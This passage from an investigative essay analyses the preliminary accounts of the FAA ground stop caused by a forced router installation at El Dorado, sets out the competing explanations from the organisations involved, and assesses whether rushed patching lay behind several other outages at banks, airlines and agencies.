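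FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes the preliminary account that FAA administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress on 1 December. On 21 October, an L3Harris technician tried and failed to install the device in El Dorado, Arkansas, and suspended the work. He returned on 13 November and again had considerable difficulty. He didn't know that the main fibre line had a fault, which kept the device from configuring itself properly. Bedford said the technician "ultimately forced it through", and a flood of messages spread from a backup copper line.

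The network began receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which made older routers unstable. Radar and radio signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. According to an early MeriTalk report, the problem began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m., after L3Harris blocked El Dorado and a second site in Amarillo, Texas, where it had replaced equipment about three weeks before. Operators cancelled about 12,500 flights that day, though not all because of the ground stop.

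The organisations involved agree about the flood but explain it differently. The accounts below come from Bedford's testimony, Scripps News' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*, KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* and Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*. The last is a *Wall Street Journal* report that draws on a review by Cisco, which made the older routers.

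| Organisation | Its explanation | Its interest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FAA | A bad installation on a faulty line exposed a weakness in the network's design | It oversees the contractor and wants money for a new network |
| Transportation Department | L3Harris configured the device wrongly and monitored the network poorly | It includes the FAA and has asked Congress for $50 billion |
| L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible, and the change to fibre made this worse | It billed the FAA $950 million in fiscal 2026 |
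| Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) | Its new device worked as the installer had configured it | It sold the device |
| Cisco | L3Harris enabled a broadcasting feature in the wrong part of the network and was slow to detect the trouble | Its older routers became unstable |

Much of this could be true at once. A faulty line could have stopped the device from configuring itself, the broadcasting feature could have turned that into a flood, and the older routers could have been unable to cope. The organisations disagree mainly about what someone should have foreseen. Sheldon Jacobson, a computer scientist interviewed by Scripps News, thinks they may be trying to avoid liability. L3Harris says it asked the router manufacturer for a software change, while HPE says nobody asked it for one. Both can be true because, according to Hindustan Times, the request went to Cisco.

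An investigator looking for a skipped step should start with the 23 days between the two attempts. If the line was already faulty on 21 October, a proper diagnosis of the first failure might have found the fault. No published account establishes when the fault arose, whether anyone investigated it, or whether the instructions required a technician to stop when configuration failed. Federal officials also asked L3Harris whether it had fully tested the particular setup in Arkansas. According to people familiar with the call, the officials felt they weren't getting direct answers.

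There was schedule pressure in the background. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Why does the FAA still rely on copper communications lines?* (2026) explains that telephone companies are ending the services the old lines depend on. By May the FAA had replaced 2,560 of 5,170 targeted lines, and it aims to finish by December 2028. In November the Transportation Department said about 70% of connections had been moved, which suggests faster work since May, although the two counts may not cover the same connections. The line at El Dorado was due for discontinuation. A contractor in this position has a reason to avoid a third trip to a remote site, but no public document shows that anyone told the technician to finish that day.

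Although the work took place on a busy Friday afternoon, the timing isn't a sign that someone was rushing, because it followed normal practice. According to MeriTalk, such work usually took place by day at remote sites and by night at major ones. That practice may have been unwise. When a senator asked about the timing, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy replied that his department had thought the site too remote to have much effect on national air traffic.

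The technician's decision also seems less strange from his position. Officials described him as an experienced Air Force veteran who had done this work many times, and said L3Harris had installed the same kind of device at least 68 times without problems. He may have thought he was finishing a difficult but routine job when he forced the installation through. An investigator using Leveson's method would next ask what his screen showed, whom he could call for help, and why L3Harris's operations centre in Florida did not quickly find a flood that an FAA employee helped trace hours later.

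Those 68 installations are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. By the 3/n rule for clean trials, they are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 4%, which could mean some 160 failures over the more than 3,600 devices planned. The Amarillo device also malfunctioned, so the number of clean installations may be overstated. Examining installations where the first attempt had failed would be more useful. If technicians had often forced those through without harm, the practice had probably become normal. If this was the only such case, the investigator should ask what made that day different.

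An older weakness also suggests that haste was not the whole explanation. In 2009, a router upgrade on the same network by L3Harris's predecessor delayed or cancelled hundreds of flights, and the FAA adopted new procedures for changes to the system. WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* reports that Bedford thinks those procedures have not been effective.

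On 2 December Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris and audit the FAA's oversight of it. According to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*, the department's early review had raised questions about testing, installation and monitoring. To find out whether pressure contributed, the inspector general would also have to ask who set the date of the second attempt and what would have happened if the technician had gone home again.

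### The bank, the airline and the other outages

JPMorgan Chase's payments slowed for several hours on 16 November. The bank blamed a software bug in its own systems and said there had been no cyberattack. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* cites an FBI official, quoted by Fox Business, who traced the problem to a software release earlier that day. The bank has not published an account of that release, which may have added a feature or corrected an error without fixing a security flaw.

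Other reports make the link to patching look stronger than it is. An unnamed source told Reuters that at least one major bank was rushing to deal with a wave of patches, according to The Business Times, but the report does not identify the bank as Chase. Another unnamed source said the federal banking regulator had contacted lenders after the outages to assess the impact, but a regulator would probably do that after any large disruption.

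United Airlines' departures stopped for about an hour the same day. The Straits Times' *United Airlines says technology outage that delayed departures has been resolved* reports 645 delays and 25 cancellations. According to a pilots' union memo seen by Reuters, United could not supply final aircraft weights, which pilots need for their calculations before take-off. A fault in a system that feeds those calculations had grounded United flights in August 2025, but it was unclear whether the same system had failed again. United gave no root cause, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether any change was involved.

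Apple attributed its disruption on 17 November to an internal update, and Marriott cited a technical issue affecting sign-ins. Neither company mentioned deadlines in its explanation. The NSA said its network went down during scheduled routine maintenance, while Clayton told Fox News that systems had failed to restart after patching that followed the PHP alert. Both statements could be true, because an agency can install an urgent patch during planned maintenance, but they don't show whether the agency shortened its tests.

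### What the first explanation got right, and what would settle the rest

The experts were right that AI was producing more urgent patches and that a hurried patch can break a working system. Their explanation fits the NSA outage, but it doesn't fit the two largest failures, because Microsoft's change was months old and the FAA's contractor was replacing hardware. Their explanation is still a guess for the Chase and United failures.

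The documents that would show whether haste contributed are mostly ordinary ones:

| Outage | Documents to request |
| --- | --- |
| Microsoft 365 | The July change request, with its purpose and any deadline, and any refused requests for newer test servers |
| Air-traffic network | Work orders for both attempts, tests of the fibre line, installation instructions, and messages about the completion date |
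| JPMorgan Chase | The release record for 16 November, with its test results and the reason for that date |
| United Airlines | The incident report and a list of changes made in the preceding days |
| Apple and Marriott | Records of what changed, which tests ran, and who approved the timing |
| NSA | The maintenance plan and the patch's test record, which may stay classified |

Investigators may struggle to obtain even these. Duffy told senators that L3Harris had refused to hand over its logs from 13 November and that he couldn't get them because the company owned them. L3Harris replied that it had given the FAA full access and that officials had begun reading the logs at its headquarters on 14 November. Both statements could be true if officials could read the logs but not take copies. Bedford also told reporters that the FAA had been unable to interview the technician, according to The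 Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*.

The power link's owners and operator could prevent a similar dispute by agreeing that the independent engineer automatically receives a copy of every control log, test result and written order about a restart date. After a failure, the engineer could interview the people on duty within a day or two, before the official explanation changes their memories.
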